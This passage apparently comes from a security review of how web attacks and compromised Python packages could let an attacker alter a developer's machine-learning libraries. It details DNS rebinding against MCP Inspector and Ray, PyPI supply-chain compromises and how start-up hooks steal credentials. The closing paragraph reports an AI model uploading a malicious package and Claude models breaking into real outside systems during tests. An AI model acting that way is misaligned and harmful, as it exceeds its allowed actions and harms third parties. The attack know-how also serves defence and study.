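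Revolver relies on attackers reusing code. It reduces each script to its abstract syntax tree, an outline of the program's structure that renaming variables doesn't change. It then looks for pairs of scripts that are at least 75% similar but that Wepawet classified differently. If the script Wepawet classified as harmless differs only by extra code that affects which instructions run, Revolver reports a possible evasion.

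From September 2012, the researchers gave Revolver every page that Wepawet examined, about 6.5 million in total, of which 265,692 were malicious. Revolver flagged 4,147 scripts as possible evasions, which fell into 155 groups based on the malicious script they resembled. The researchers inspected all the groups and concluded that all but five were intended evasions. In four of those five, the script had crashed before reaching its exploit.

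The paper gives no comparable figure for evasions that Revolver missed. Revolver must already have seen a version of the script without the evasion, so it cannot recognise an attack written from scratch. It also has nothing to compare if the server never sends it the malicious code. Revolver does not classify pages itself, and the researchers used its reports to repair Wepawet. Attackers introduced new evasions within days of some of these repairs. They were evidently testing their code on Wepawet. One attacker submitted an exploit that could never run because of a mistaken version check, then submitted a corrected copy 13 minutes later.

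Prophiler's miss rate of around half a percent therefore does not mean that scanners found 99.5% of malicious pages. Two years after the Prophiler paper, a team with three of the same researchers was finding whole families of attacks that Prophiler's reference tool had classified as harmless.

### Exploiting the browser

When the malicious code arrives, it usually has to exploit a vulnerability, a mistake in the software that lets an attacker take control. In the years these papers cover, this mistake was often in a plug-in, such as Flash, Java or Adobe Reader, rather than the browser. If the exploit works, the attacker's code runs in the browser's process with the browser's privileges. Depending on how the computer is set up, that may be enough to control the system, or the attacker may need to gain more privileges first. Many exploits fail because the attacker cannot be sure which software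 versions the visitor has, and then no malware reaches the machine.

An update that removes the vulnerability stops the exploit. By one estimate, 45% of internet users had an outdated browser around 2010, so attackers could exploit flaws that already had fixes. The major browsers now download updates automatically, although users often have to restart the browser to apply them. Plug-ins have largely disappeared. Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020, and the major browsers no longer run Flash or Java plug-ins.

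The other big change is the sandbox, which runs a page's code in a process with very limited privileges. According to Dens and Bogaard, Chrome in early 2015 already ran its tabs and plug-ins in sandboxed processes that had to go through the main process to reach the outside world. Firefox still ran all web content in a single process, though its developers had been working on a sandboxed design since 2009. Firefox has since moved to sandboxed processes. An attacker who takes over one of these processes normally cannot write to the user's disk and needs a second vulnerability to escape the sandbox before installing anything.

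Attackers still find such combinations. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix, and automatic updates offer no protection until the fix arrives. The vendor Browser.lol writes that zero-day attacks mostly target selected people, such as diplomats. It also cites Switzerland's national cyber security office as saying that opening a website is enough to infect a device only in very rare cases. The office's statement is second-hand here, but a vendor in this field has little reason to understate the danger. Someone with a working chain of exploits for a current browser would probably have a more rewarding use for it than degrading a rival's image classifier.

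(A web page can also send requests to other programs that are running on the visitor's computer, and this does not require a sandbox escape. The next section covers such attacks on machine-learning tools.)

### Stopping an attack while the page loads

The newest of the three systems tries to recognise an attack within seconds of a click, so that the computer can cut the connection before the malware is in place. For *Prediction of drive-by download attacks on Twitter* (2019), Javed, Burnap and Rana collected tweets with links about the 2016 European football championship and the 2016 Olympic Games. They opened the links from a sample of each set in a honeypot, a monitored machine that is meant to be attacked. The honeypot classified a page as malicious if the visit caused a forbidden change, such as the creation of a program file. They found 975 malicious links in about 7,500 football tweets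 and around 525 in about 5,000 Olympic tweets.

Their model uses 54 measurements of the machine's activity, such as processor load and network traffic, which it takes once a second. It combines these with 24 facts about the tweet and the account behind it, such as the number of followers. The main measure of success is the F-measure:

F = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The F-measure combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of malicious pages that set off an alarm. The researchers report an F-measure of 0.99 one second after the click when they trained and tested the model on football tweets. It fell to 0.833 on the Olympic tweets, which the model had never seen, with a false-positive rate of 15.2%. The best result on those tweets was 0.862, five seconds after the click.

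For the Olympic tweets, the paper reports a precision of 0.861, a recall of 0.834 and an F-measure of 0.833 at one second. The formula for the F-measure gives 0.847 from that precision and recall. An F-measure cannot be lower than both precision and recall if all three describe the same class of pages, so the published values are probably averages over the malicious and the harmless pages. If so, the recall is the share of all pages that were classified correctly, and the model got about one page in six wrong.

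The drop from 0.99 probably indicates fairly how well such a system would perform on new attacks. Javed and colleagues found that the tweet data raised the F-measure on the Olympic links by an average of 24%, but a developer who arrives from a search engine or a documentation page has no tweet to analyse. The model also misses attacks that finish within the first second.

Two of the three systems help researchers analyse pages in bulk, and the third is a prototype, so none is a product that a developer might have forgotten to install. On an ordinary laptop, whether a drive-by download succeeds depends on the defences that come with the browser and operating system, and the citations in Grosse and colleagues' argument do not cover these defences.

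### Persuading the visitor to run something

According to Browser.lol, most infections now start when a visitor falls for a fake download, a fake update or an instruction to paste a command. This does not require a browser vulnerability. The page's code can stay inside the sandbox because the visitor runs the file or command outside it, with their own permissions.

The victim does not have to visit the page regularly. In December 2022 the FBI warned that criminals were buying search advertisements that impersonated real businesses and linked to lookalike websites with malware for download. A developer searching for a PyTorch build for an unusual graphics card could easily end up on such a site. The site could also offer the tampered precompiled library that the 2019 manuscript mentions.

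Developers may even be easier than other people to persuade to paste a command into a terminal, because they do it all the time, while an office worker may find the instruction strange. Many legitimate projects publish their installation instructions in this form, so a convincing imitation has to differ only in what the command fetches.

A browser can warn about a download from a known malicious address or about a file that few people have downloaded before, and an operating system can ask for confirmation before it opens a program from an unknown publisher. Developers get less protection from these checks because they often have good reason to run unsigned, rarely used programs and are used to dismissing the warnings. The checks may not apply at all to a pasted command, since the browser does not handle the download. An employer can restrict what staff install, but this is difficult for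 staff who install new libraries every week as part of their job.

### Installing the malware

Malware meant to stay on a machine usually writes itself to the disk. Dens and Bogaard explain that it may also change configuration files to restart after a reboot, and that it often downloads further components. What it does next depends on who wrote it. Javed and colleagues mention a ransomware infection that began with a drive-by download and locked up the systems of a small city in Washington State for four days.

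Antivirus programs search for known malicious patterns and for suspicious behaviour. Patterns alone did badly against the pages that Prophiler was meant to find. Canali and colleagues cite earlier studies in which traditional antivirus tools missed 65% to 80% of them. Behaviour is more informative, and most malware can be monitored this way because it uses the same operating-system functions as any other program. But suspicious behaviour is hard to pick out from a computer's ordinary activity. Puttaroo opened about 110,000 potentially malicious websites on Windows 7 machines and recorded the changes to files, processes and settings. Filtering out behaviour he had already judged harmless removed an average of 96.96% of the recorded data. He also found that background activity differed considerably between patched and unpatched copies of the same operating system, so the list of harmless behaviour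 needs regular updating.

A monitor like this has a fair chance of detecting a new program that sets itself to run at every start-up. An edit to a file in a Python library stands out much less, because pip writes to the same folders whenever the developer installs or updates a package.

### From an infected machine to an altered library

Several steps separate infecting a machine from altering a library on it, but Grosse and colleagues write about infecting a machine with "the malicious code" as though the two were the same. Most malware steals passwords or encrypts files and doesn't affect how a neural network is initialized, so the attacker needs a program written to find and alter the developer's copy of PyTorch.

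On a typical personal machine, permissions do little to stop malware from changing libraries. Developers tend to keep each project's libraries in a separate folder, called a virtual environment, inside their own user account. They, and any program running under their account, can install and remove libraries there without an administrator's password. If an administrator has installed a library for everyone on the machine, ordinary users can normally read its files but not change them, so malware would first have to gain administrator rights. Without those rights, in many set-ups, it could still add a library or a start-up hook to the user's own part of the system.

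Python does not block the change either, because it runs a library's files on import without checking for a signature from the publisher. It does compare a source file with the compiled copy it keeps from earlier runs, but only to detect when that copy is out of date. If the source file has changed, Python recompiles it. The malware could also leave PyTorch's files alone and add a malicious dependency of the kind Gao and colleagues describe.

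Making the change last is harder. Upgrading PyTorch or creating a new environment for the next project normally replaces the altered files with clean ones. The malware would have to stay on the machine and repeat the change each time, which gives antivirus software more chances to find it. If it made the change only once, the important training run would have to take place before the next upgrade.

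All of this seems manageable for a competent programmer, and much easier than breaking out of a current browser. But it is extra work that depends on the target, and the sentence about a simple drive-by download leaves it out.

### Reaching a shared training cluster

Many developers write and test code on the laptop they use for browsing, then train their larger networks on a cluster, a group of computers with many GPUs that a company or university department shares. An altered library on the laptop affects only the small test runs there, unless the developer copies the entire environment to the cluster. Developers usually send just the code and a list of the libraries it needs, and the cluster uses its own copies or downloads clean ones.

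A drive-by download on the cluster is unlikely, since people do not normally browse the web on machines that run training jobs. The attacker would have to reach the cluster from the developer's laptop, by stealing the developer's login key or using a connection that is already open. Malware running under the developer's account may well be able to do either, although a stolen key is less useful if the cluster also requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

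With the developer's login, the attacker could alter the libraries in the developer's own folders on the cluster, which would be enough to sabotage that person's training runs. Changing the copy everyone uses would normally require an administrator's account. Some clusters run each job in a container, a packaged system with its own libraries, built from a central image. There, the attacker would need permission to publish a new image or change its build instructions. A small research group with one shared account and a folder everyone can write to would be a much easier target.

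### How simple the attack is now

In 2013, calling the infection itself "simple" was defensible. Many people had outdated browsers full of vulnerable plug-ins, and ready-made exploit packs let people with modest skills attack them. The word was already less apt for the attack Grosse and colleagues had in mind, because a saboteur needs to infect the particular people who train a particular network. The criminals behind exploit packs could attack millions of visitors and settle for the few whose browsers were vulnerable. The measurements also come mostly from Windows machines, often with real or imitated copies of Internet Explorer, so they are weak evidence about developers on Linux or a Mac.

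To carry out a silent drive-by download against an up-to-date browser, an attacker now has to find a vulnerability that has no fix yet, and usually a way out of the sandbox as well. A large share of internet users once lacked these defences. Today, those who lack them are mostly people who have put off updates for a long time or who use a browser its maker no longer supports.

Persuading a developer to paste in a command or install a fake build is still technically simple, and it works on a fully updated machine. None of these studies measured how often it would succeed against people who train neural networks. However, an attacker who chooses this route hardly needs a drive-by download. If a developer is willing to install a stranger's library, the attacker can put the altered initialization directly in that library instead of using separate malware to find and edit another one.

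## Web pages that attack machine-learning tools on the developer's own machine

A web page can attack a developer's computer without breaking out of the browser if another program on that computer will run commands for it. Many machine-learning tools, including notebooks and dashboards, contain a small web server, which the developer opens in a browser at an address such as 127.0.0.1, also called localhost. This address always leads back to the same machine, and other computers normally cannot reach it, so the makers of some tools saw no need for a login. They assumed that any request from the machine came from the person using it. However, requests can also come from a website's code, which the browser runs on the same machine when the developer visits the site.

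### How a page can reach a local program

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which by default prevents a script from one origin from reading another origin's responses. An origin is the combination of a protocol (http or https), a host name and a port, a number that distinguishes the servers on one machine. Without this policy, any page could read the email of a visitor who was logged in to a webmail site.

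The same-origin policy restricts reading more than sending. Pages have always been able to load images from other sites and submit forms to them, so a browser will send simple requests to another origin even though it hides the response from the script. Before sending other kinds of requests, it checks whether the other server allows them. In cross-site request forgery, a page makes the visitor's browser send an unchecked request that changes something on another server. MDN's *Local network access* gives the example of a page that changes the settings of the visitor's router. If a local tool starts a program whenever it receives a certain simple request, the attacker does not need to see the response.

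DNS rebinding gets around the policy. DNS translates host names into numeric addresses, and a domain's owner controls which addresses it returns for that domain. The master's thesis *Local Network Access Standard* (van Ieperen, 2026) describes the attack. When the victim opens a page on the attacker's domain, DNS returns the address of the attacker's public server, marked as valid for only a short time. The page's script waits until that time is up, then sends another request to the same name, and this time DNS returns a local address. Because the protocol, name and port have not changed, the browser treats the local program as part of the attacker's site, so the script can send it requests and read the responses.

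DNS rebinding works mainly against programs that don't require a login. GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* notes that the browser still treats the page as part of the attacker's domain, so it doesn't send any login it has stored for the local program.

### MCP Inspector

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Developers can test these connections with MCP Inspector, an open-source program from Anthropic. Inspector has a web interface and a proxy, a local server that starts the program under test when the interface sends it a command. The design relied on nobody else sending the proxy commands. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the interface and the proxy.

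The security company Tenable, one of two teams to report the flaw, found that the proxy accepted requests from any origin and ran whatever command they contained. A web page could therefore run commands with the permissions of the developer who had started the tool. Tenable writes that visiting a malicious website was enough, "with no other prerequisites", although the Inspector had to be running. By default the proxy also accepted connections from other machines on the network, so someone on the same Wi-Fi could send it commands without a web page.

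Tenable reported more than 38,000 downloads of the Inspector a week, though the number of users may be different. Some users may not have realised they were running it. Lumelsky (2025) explains in the other team's account, *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, that a command in the quickstart guide for MCP's Python kit launched the Inspector automatically. But someone who only trains image classifiers would have had little reason to use it.

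Anthropic received the first report on 26 March 2025 and Lumelsky's on 18 April, and the public advisory followed on 13 June. Both teams demonstrated the attack, and neither reports any victims. Version 0.14.1 generates a random session token at start-up and rejects requests that lack it. The proxy now listens only on localhost and accepts requests only from the Inspector's own local origins. Developers can still switch the token off with a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY". Lumelsky warns that some projects install their own copy of the Inspector, so updating the main copy may leave an old one behind.

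### Ray

Ray is used more directly for training neural networks. It is an open-source framework, maintained by Anyscale, that spreads Python programs over many processors or computers. Developers also run it on their own machines when writing and testing code. Its job interface is designed to run the code people send it, and it had no login. A 2023 report had already described this as a vulnerability. Anyscale called the report irrelevant, citing the documentation's description of Ray's intended use, according to OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023).

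OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), the advisory for the newer flaw, CVE-2025-62593, describes how Ray's developers tried to keep browsers out. Every request carries a User-Agent header, which identifies the program sending it and starts with "Mozilla" in all common browsers. Ray rejected requests to submit a job if the header started with that word. The developers called this check "very weak" in a code comment, but assumed that a script on a web page could not change the header. The web standard allows scripts to change it, and they can do so in Firefox and Safari. Chrome was safe only because a bug kept it from following the standard.

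Combined with DNS rebinding, this let a malicious page or advertisement submit a job to Ray on the visitor's machine and run any command there. The researcher who demonstrated the attack got it to work repeatedly on Macs on several home networks around Seattle. The advisory rates the flaw critical, with a score of 9.4 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it one level lower, as important, because an attack needs both a visit from the user and DNS rebinding.

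It is unclear whether anyone has used the flaw against a developer's browser. In *RondoDox Botnet*, Godinho reports that the operators of a network of hijacked devices tried to exploit the flaw from 24 November 2025, two days before its official publication. They sent their requests directly to honeypots on the internet, without using a browser. The requests had a User-Agent that started with "Mozilla", which Ray rejects, so these attempts could not have succeeded. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded only a proof of concept as of 28 November.

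CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to patch Ray or stop using it, as The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports. The listing confirms real attacks, but CISA does not publish their details. The attackers may have gone through developers' browsers or contacted exposed Ray servers directly, as the RondoDox operators tried to do.

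Ray 2.52.0 fixes the flaw. It also adds a login based on a token, but leaves this off by default.

### From a command to an altered library

Either flaw would have given an attacker the access that Grosse and colleagues assume, because commands run under a developer's account can normally change that developer's libraries. These attacks fit the phrase "simple drive-by download" much better than an exploit against a current browser does, because they need neither a memory bug nor a sandbox escape.

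A page can harm only visitors who are running the vulnerable tool, so its victims are also the kind an attacker wants. In Ray's case, the attack might even reach a training cluster. According to the advisory, a page can use a developer's browser to attack Ray installations elsewhere on a private company network. If the cluster runs an old version of Ray and the developer's laptop can connect to it, the attacker would not need to steal a login key first.

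However, Tenable, Lumelsky, Godinho and The Next Web do not describe anyone using these flaws to alter a library or a network's initial weights. The Next Web does describe ShadowRay, an earlier campaign that used a different weakness in Ray servers exposed to the internet. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the machines and took credentials, source code and models.

### Logins and checks on the request's origin

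A login that is on by default stops both kinds of attack, as long as the page cannot discover the secret. Jupyter, a popular notebook program, creates a session token by default, and Lumelsky compares the Inspector's new token to Jupyter's. Ray's token is less useful because developers have to know it exists and turn it on, and those who never think about web attacks on localhost are the least likely to do so.

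A tool can also check where a request came from. The Origin header names the origin of the page that sent the request, and the Host header names the server the browser believes it is contacting. A page's script can change the User-Agent header but not these two. In an ordinary cross-site request, the Origin header identifies the attacker's site. After DNS rebinding, the Host header contains the attacker's domain even though the request goes to localhost. Browsers omit the Origin header from some requests, including simple same-origin ones, so a tool needs to check the Host header as well.

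Lumelsky writes that the origin check in MCP Inspector 0.14.1 rules out the attack from public websites, but this depends on comparing origins correctly. Van Ieperen describes driver software from the computer maker ASUS that checked only whether the origin contained ASUS's domain. An attacker could pass the check by registering their own domain and putting ASUS's domain in front of it.

### Permission prompts for the local network

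These defences depend on the makers of each tool. Browser makers have started to add one that covers every tool. WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft web standard, divides addresses into public addresses, local addresses, which are meaningful only within the current network, and loopback addresses, which lead back to the machine itself. If a public page tries to contact a local or loopback address, the browser must ask the user for permission. An earlier proposal required the local server to opt in, but this caused compatibility problems, according to van Ieperen.

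Under the draft, the browser checks the numeric address it has connected to, so changing the DNS answer no longer hides the destination. A page must also use encrypted https to ask for permission. This is a serious obstacle to rebinding, because the protocol has to stay the same throughout the attack and many local tools use plain http. Van Ieperen concludes that the prompts are effective against traditional DNS rebinding, but leaves closer study of this to future work.

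The draft also closes an older loophole by counting 0.0.0.0 as a loopback address. Some systems treat this address as another way to reach the same machine. Lumelsky used it in the attack on MCP Inspector in mid-2025, when Chrome and Firefox still let public pages send requests to it.

Chrome introduced its prompt in version 142, in October 2025. According to the software company Visualware, version 147 extended it in April 2026 to WebSockets, connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time. Notebooks commonly use them to run code. Edge, Brave and Opera share Chrome's underlying code and have the same restrictions.

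Firefox followed more slowly. Mozilla's *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox* says that version 149 turned the protection on for users of strict tracking protection. Mozilla gradually released it to other desktop users from version 151 to 153, with Android to come later, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls* reports that version 154 extended the protection to WebSockets.

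Safari is further behind. In July 2026 a developer was still adding the basic check to WebKit, Safari's engine, and Gower (2026) notes in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* that no native permission prompt existed yet. Chrome had the prompt first, which is unfortunate for Ray users because it was the only one of the three browsers that the Ray attack did not affect.

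Even Chrome's version has gaps. According to the draft, Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, checks pages that load a local address inside a frame, but not pages that send the whole tab or a pop-up window there. The visitor is more likely to notice a redirected tab or a pop-up, but either can still trigger an action in a tool that responds to simple requests. Chromium also does not restrict requests from one local address to another, so a page on a compromised office server could contact tools elsewhere on the network.

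Much then depends on how people respond to the prompt. Van Ieperen crawled 45,000 websites and found many requests to local devices, mostly from bot-detection scripts, developers' mistakes and sites trying to contact their own apps. If harmless sites cause frequent prompts, people may get used to accepting them. The draft lets a browser treat one approval as covering every service on the local network. According to Chao (2026), in *Intent to Ship*, Chrome has planned to separate access to the user's own machine from access to other devices. Even with that separation, someone who lets a site contact one program on their machine could still be exposing the others.

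An employer can make this decision for its staff. When Chrome for Developers (2025) announced the prompt, it also promised a setting that lets organisations refuse the permission in advance for sites they choose. If a tool accepts connections from the whole network, as MCP Inspector once did, another computer can contact it directly, and no browser setting prevents that.

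## Compromised packages and what attackers did with them

Attackers can also put malicious code where developers get their libraries, and they have done this to machine-learning software several times since 2022.

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Some have names that differ from a popular package's by a likely typo, and others depend on someone sharing them. People create about 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, so checking them all is difficult. The incidents below were harder for developers to avoid because the victims requested a well-known package by its correct name and still received malicious code.

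### The PyTorch nightly build of December 2022

PyTorch offers nightly builds, test versions with the latest changes, from its own package index. In late 2022 the Linux nightly builds depended on a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch also kept there. An outsider uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. When pip found the name in both places, it installed the copy from PyPI by default. This attack, which security researchers call dependency confusion, did not require breaking into a PyTorch account or changing PyTorch's code.

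PyTorch learned of the package at about 4:40 pm GMT on 30 December. Anyone who had installed the Linux nightly build with pip since 25 December could have received it, but users of the stable releases could not.

The malicious program ran only when a script imported the triton module. PyTorch did not import triton by default, so some people who installed the package probably never ran the program. When it ran, it collected the user's SSH keys (which open connections to other computers), environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys) and the first 1,000 files in the home folder. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more and sent the rest in encrypted DNS queries.

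The person who uploaded the package later claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, according to the cloud security company Wiz (2022). Victims cannot verify the deletion, and collecting their SSH keys went well beyond what was needed to show that the package name was unclaimed.

PyTorch replaced torchtriton with a dependency called pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. This incident is the closest here to the attack of Grosse and colleagues, because torchtriton was a dependency of PyTorch itself. However, PyTorch describes the malicious package only as collecting and uploading data.

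### Ultralytics in December 2024

Ultralytics is a library for training and running models that find objects in images. Its developers used GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build and publishing steps automatically. The service can keep files from earlier runs in a cache to save time. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that an attacker tampered with this cache, so the project's own release process built malicious code into two versions and published them.

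The first of these, version 8.3.41, appeared at 20:51 UTC on 4 December and stayed up until 09:15 the next morning, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*. Version 8.3.42 followed on 5 December and was available for an hour. On 7 December the attacker published two more versions without going through GitHub Actions, using a PyPI token (a stored credential for uploading packages) that nobody had revoked. PyPI thinks the token may have been left over from before the project switched to Trusted Publishing, which issues a short-lived credential for each release.

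PyPI could use its records to distinguish the two rounds. The first two versions had provenance data linking them to the project's release process, while the other two had neither provenance data nor matching activity in the source repository.

*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the code installed XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency. XMRig used the victims' processors to earn money for the attacker, and this activity exposed it. Google Colab, a service for running notebooks on Google's computers, has an abuse detection system that flagged suspicious activity within hours, according to Plushcap's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*, a summary of Snyk's article. Users also noticed unusual processor use, and maintainers found differences between the code on GitHub and the packages on PyPI.

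### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is a library that lets programs call language models from many companies through one interface. Organisations can also run it as a proxy, a server that forwards requests and can store the access keys for several model providers. Many people install LiteLLM without choosing to, because agent frameworks and other tools depend on it.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the project's first compromise to 24 March 2026 and identifies the malicious versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The attackers got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM ran as one of its automated security checks. A compromise of Trivy exposed a token for publishing packages, which the attackers used to upload their versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. They also published malicious releases of telnyx, a package for communications services, and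 those releases remained available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

LiteLLM reports that its two malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, and later articles repeat this figure. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, which blocks further downloads. PyPI's figure is probably right, because its timeline puts the first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, well after a 40-minute exposure would have ended.

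The download count also suggests that the attack lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes rather than 40 minutes. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, well below the recorded number of malicious downloads, but about 258,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes. Using the longer duration, just under half of the installations during the attack took the newest version available instead of a fixed earlier one.

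Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM contained malicious code that ran when a program imported the proxy module. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that version 1.82.8 also had a Python start-up hook, so the code could run even if a developer never used the proxy. PyPI writes that the malware ran "on install", but HiddenLayer's account suggests that it ran slightly later, on import or the next time Python started. The code searched for credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

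A mistake by the attackers exposed the theft. Their code created new processes in an endless loop until the host machine stopped working, according to the security company Trend Micro. This mistake is easy to make with a start-up hook, because if the hook starts another copy of Python, that copy runs the hook too. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the company was the first to report the malware to PyPI. FutureSearch also saw that someone used the LiteLLM owner's GitHub account to close the public warning while hundreds of bots spammed the discussion, and concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the account.

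PyPI received 13 reports in all. If the attackers had written the loop correctly, the theft could have gone on for much longer.

Five months later, the security company CloudSEK tried to identify the victims from stolen data that the attackers had left in public. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports that CloudSEK found more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines, which are automated processes that assemble and test software. These pipelines often have access to many of a company's keys.

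The pipeline figure is much larger than PyPI's download count, so it cannot be just the number of machines that fetched the package from PyPI. Some companies keep their own copies of packages, so one download can supply many machines. The total may also include pipelines that could be accessed with stolen credentials. Ofonagoro (2026) writes more cautiously in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases "may have" exposed these organisations' credentials.

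According to PyPI, malware on a developer's machine can collect tokens for PyPI or GitHub, which attackers then use to compromise that developer's packages and reach more developers. In May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign produced malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python package for using Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM was not affected this time because it contacts Mistral's service directly and does not install the mistralai package.

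### LiteLLM again in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM introduced a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks. In October an attacker used that pipeline to build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May. Someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository, and the file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly and removed the file. They listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

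On 10 October, four and a half months later, the attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The system could propose code changes on GitHub, so it held a GitHub token. That token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, had unrestricted permissions, and worked without the extra login checks that GitHub normally requires for sensitive actions.

The attacker then ran automated jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with permission to maintain the code. Next, the attacker set out to change the release process so that it would take the package from a malicious repository. The attacker first tried to get this change approved as an ordinary proposal, but tight restrictions on who could approve it prevented this, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the restrictions off.

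A release normally needed approval from a special account on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could publish fixes faster. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens because this would look more normal in the logs.

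The malicious version went public at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI downloads stopped by 13:23. Stopping downloads of the container images took until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to them.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM release, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models they could reach. Criminals use such accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

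Martin also reports that investigators linked the March attack to a hacking group called TeamPCP, and that Australian police have charged two men they allege are members. The October attacker remained unidentified.

### How the start-up hooks worked

Installing LiteLLM 1.107.0 placed three extra files in site-packages, the folder where Python keeps installed libraries. Singh (2026) analysed them in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. The smallest, a 12-byte .pth file, was a start-up hook containing a single instruction to import the second file, a credential stealer. Starting any Python program that used the same folder therefore also started the stealer.

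The third file was called sitecustomize.py. Python looks for a module with this name when it starts, so that administrators can adjust settings for everyone on a machine. The attacker's version started a background process. Every hour, this process looked up a server address in a file on GitHub, ran the stealer again, and downloaded and ran whatever code the server supplied.

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) also describes theft through start-up hooks. Python 3.18 will ignore executable lines in .pth files. That change would have disabled the 12-byte .pth file as written, but it would not have stopped sitecustomize.py, which is an ordinary module.

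All seven LiteLLM wheels contained the three files, but Singh found that neither the GitHub repository nor the source archive on PyPI included them. The archive's only trace of them was an extra line in the build settings that told the build tool to include another folder. A developer therefore had to inspect the wheel itself to see the files.

If the developer of the clothing classifier had installed LiteLLM for another purpose in the same environment as PyTorch, the hook would run before the first line of the training script, even though the script never mentions LiteLLM. A hook like this could wait for the script to import PyTorch and then replace the function that draws the initial weights, much as the malicious dependency that Gao and colleagues describe replaces other functions. An attacker could also use the hourly download to add this behavior later, after finding out what the victim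 was working on. Separate virtual environments would help somewhat, since a hook installed in one does not normally run in another, but malicious code with the developer's permissions can still read files outside its environment.

### Two agent-framework releases in November 2026

Microsoft Agent Framework is a set of libraries for building AI agents. Developers can install it through agent-framework, a meta-package that mainly installs the other packages. On 17 November 2026, two malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, appeared on PyPI 33 minutes apart.

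*Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, an article by the security company Aikido, reports that the danger lasted from 20:35 UTC to roughly 21:20. The second release came 33 minutes after the first, so it was available for only about 12 minutes. Both releases ran a credential stealer every time Python started, targeting credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud service and for the automated build systems Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions. Version 1.26.2 also looked for a temporary identity token that some GitHub Actions jobs can request.

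Aikido warns that even 45 minutes "adds up" for a package with about 190,000 downloads a month, though at an average rate that is only about 200 downloads, far fewer than for either LiteLLM attack. The number matters less if some of those downloads were by build systems with wide access, which Aikido considers the most serious cases. A build that downloads its libraries again each time can pick up a malicious version minutes after its release, without anyone deciding to update.

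### Model files that run code

Opening a model can also run a stranger's code. PyTorch has traditionally saved models using pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions on the machine that opens the file. Python's documentation therefore warns people to open pickle files only if they trust the source.

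Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has by default accepted only weights and a few other simple kinds of data. Developers sometimes turn this restriction off to open an older file, which makes loading the model as risky as importing an unknown library. The safetensors format stores the numbers without any executable code.

Attacks through downloaded models mostly affect people who build on a network someone else trained. The victim in the 2019 manuscript trains a new network from random weights and does not need to open a downloaded one.

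### A malicious package from an AI model

In one recent case, an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this test and others in which Claude models broke into real outside systems.

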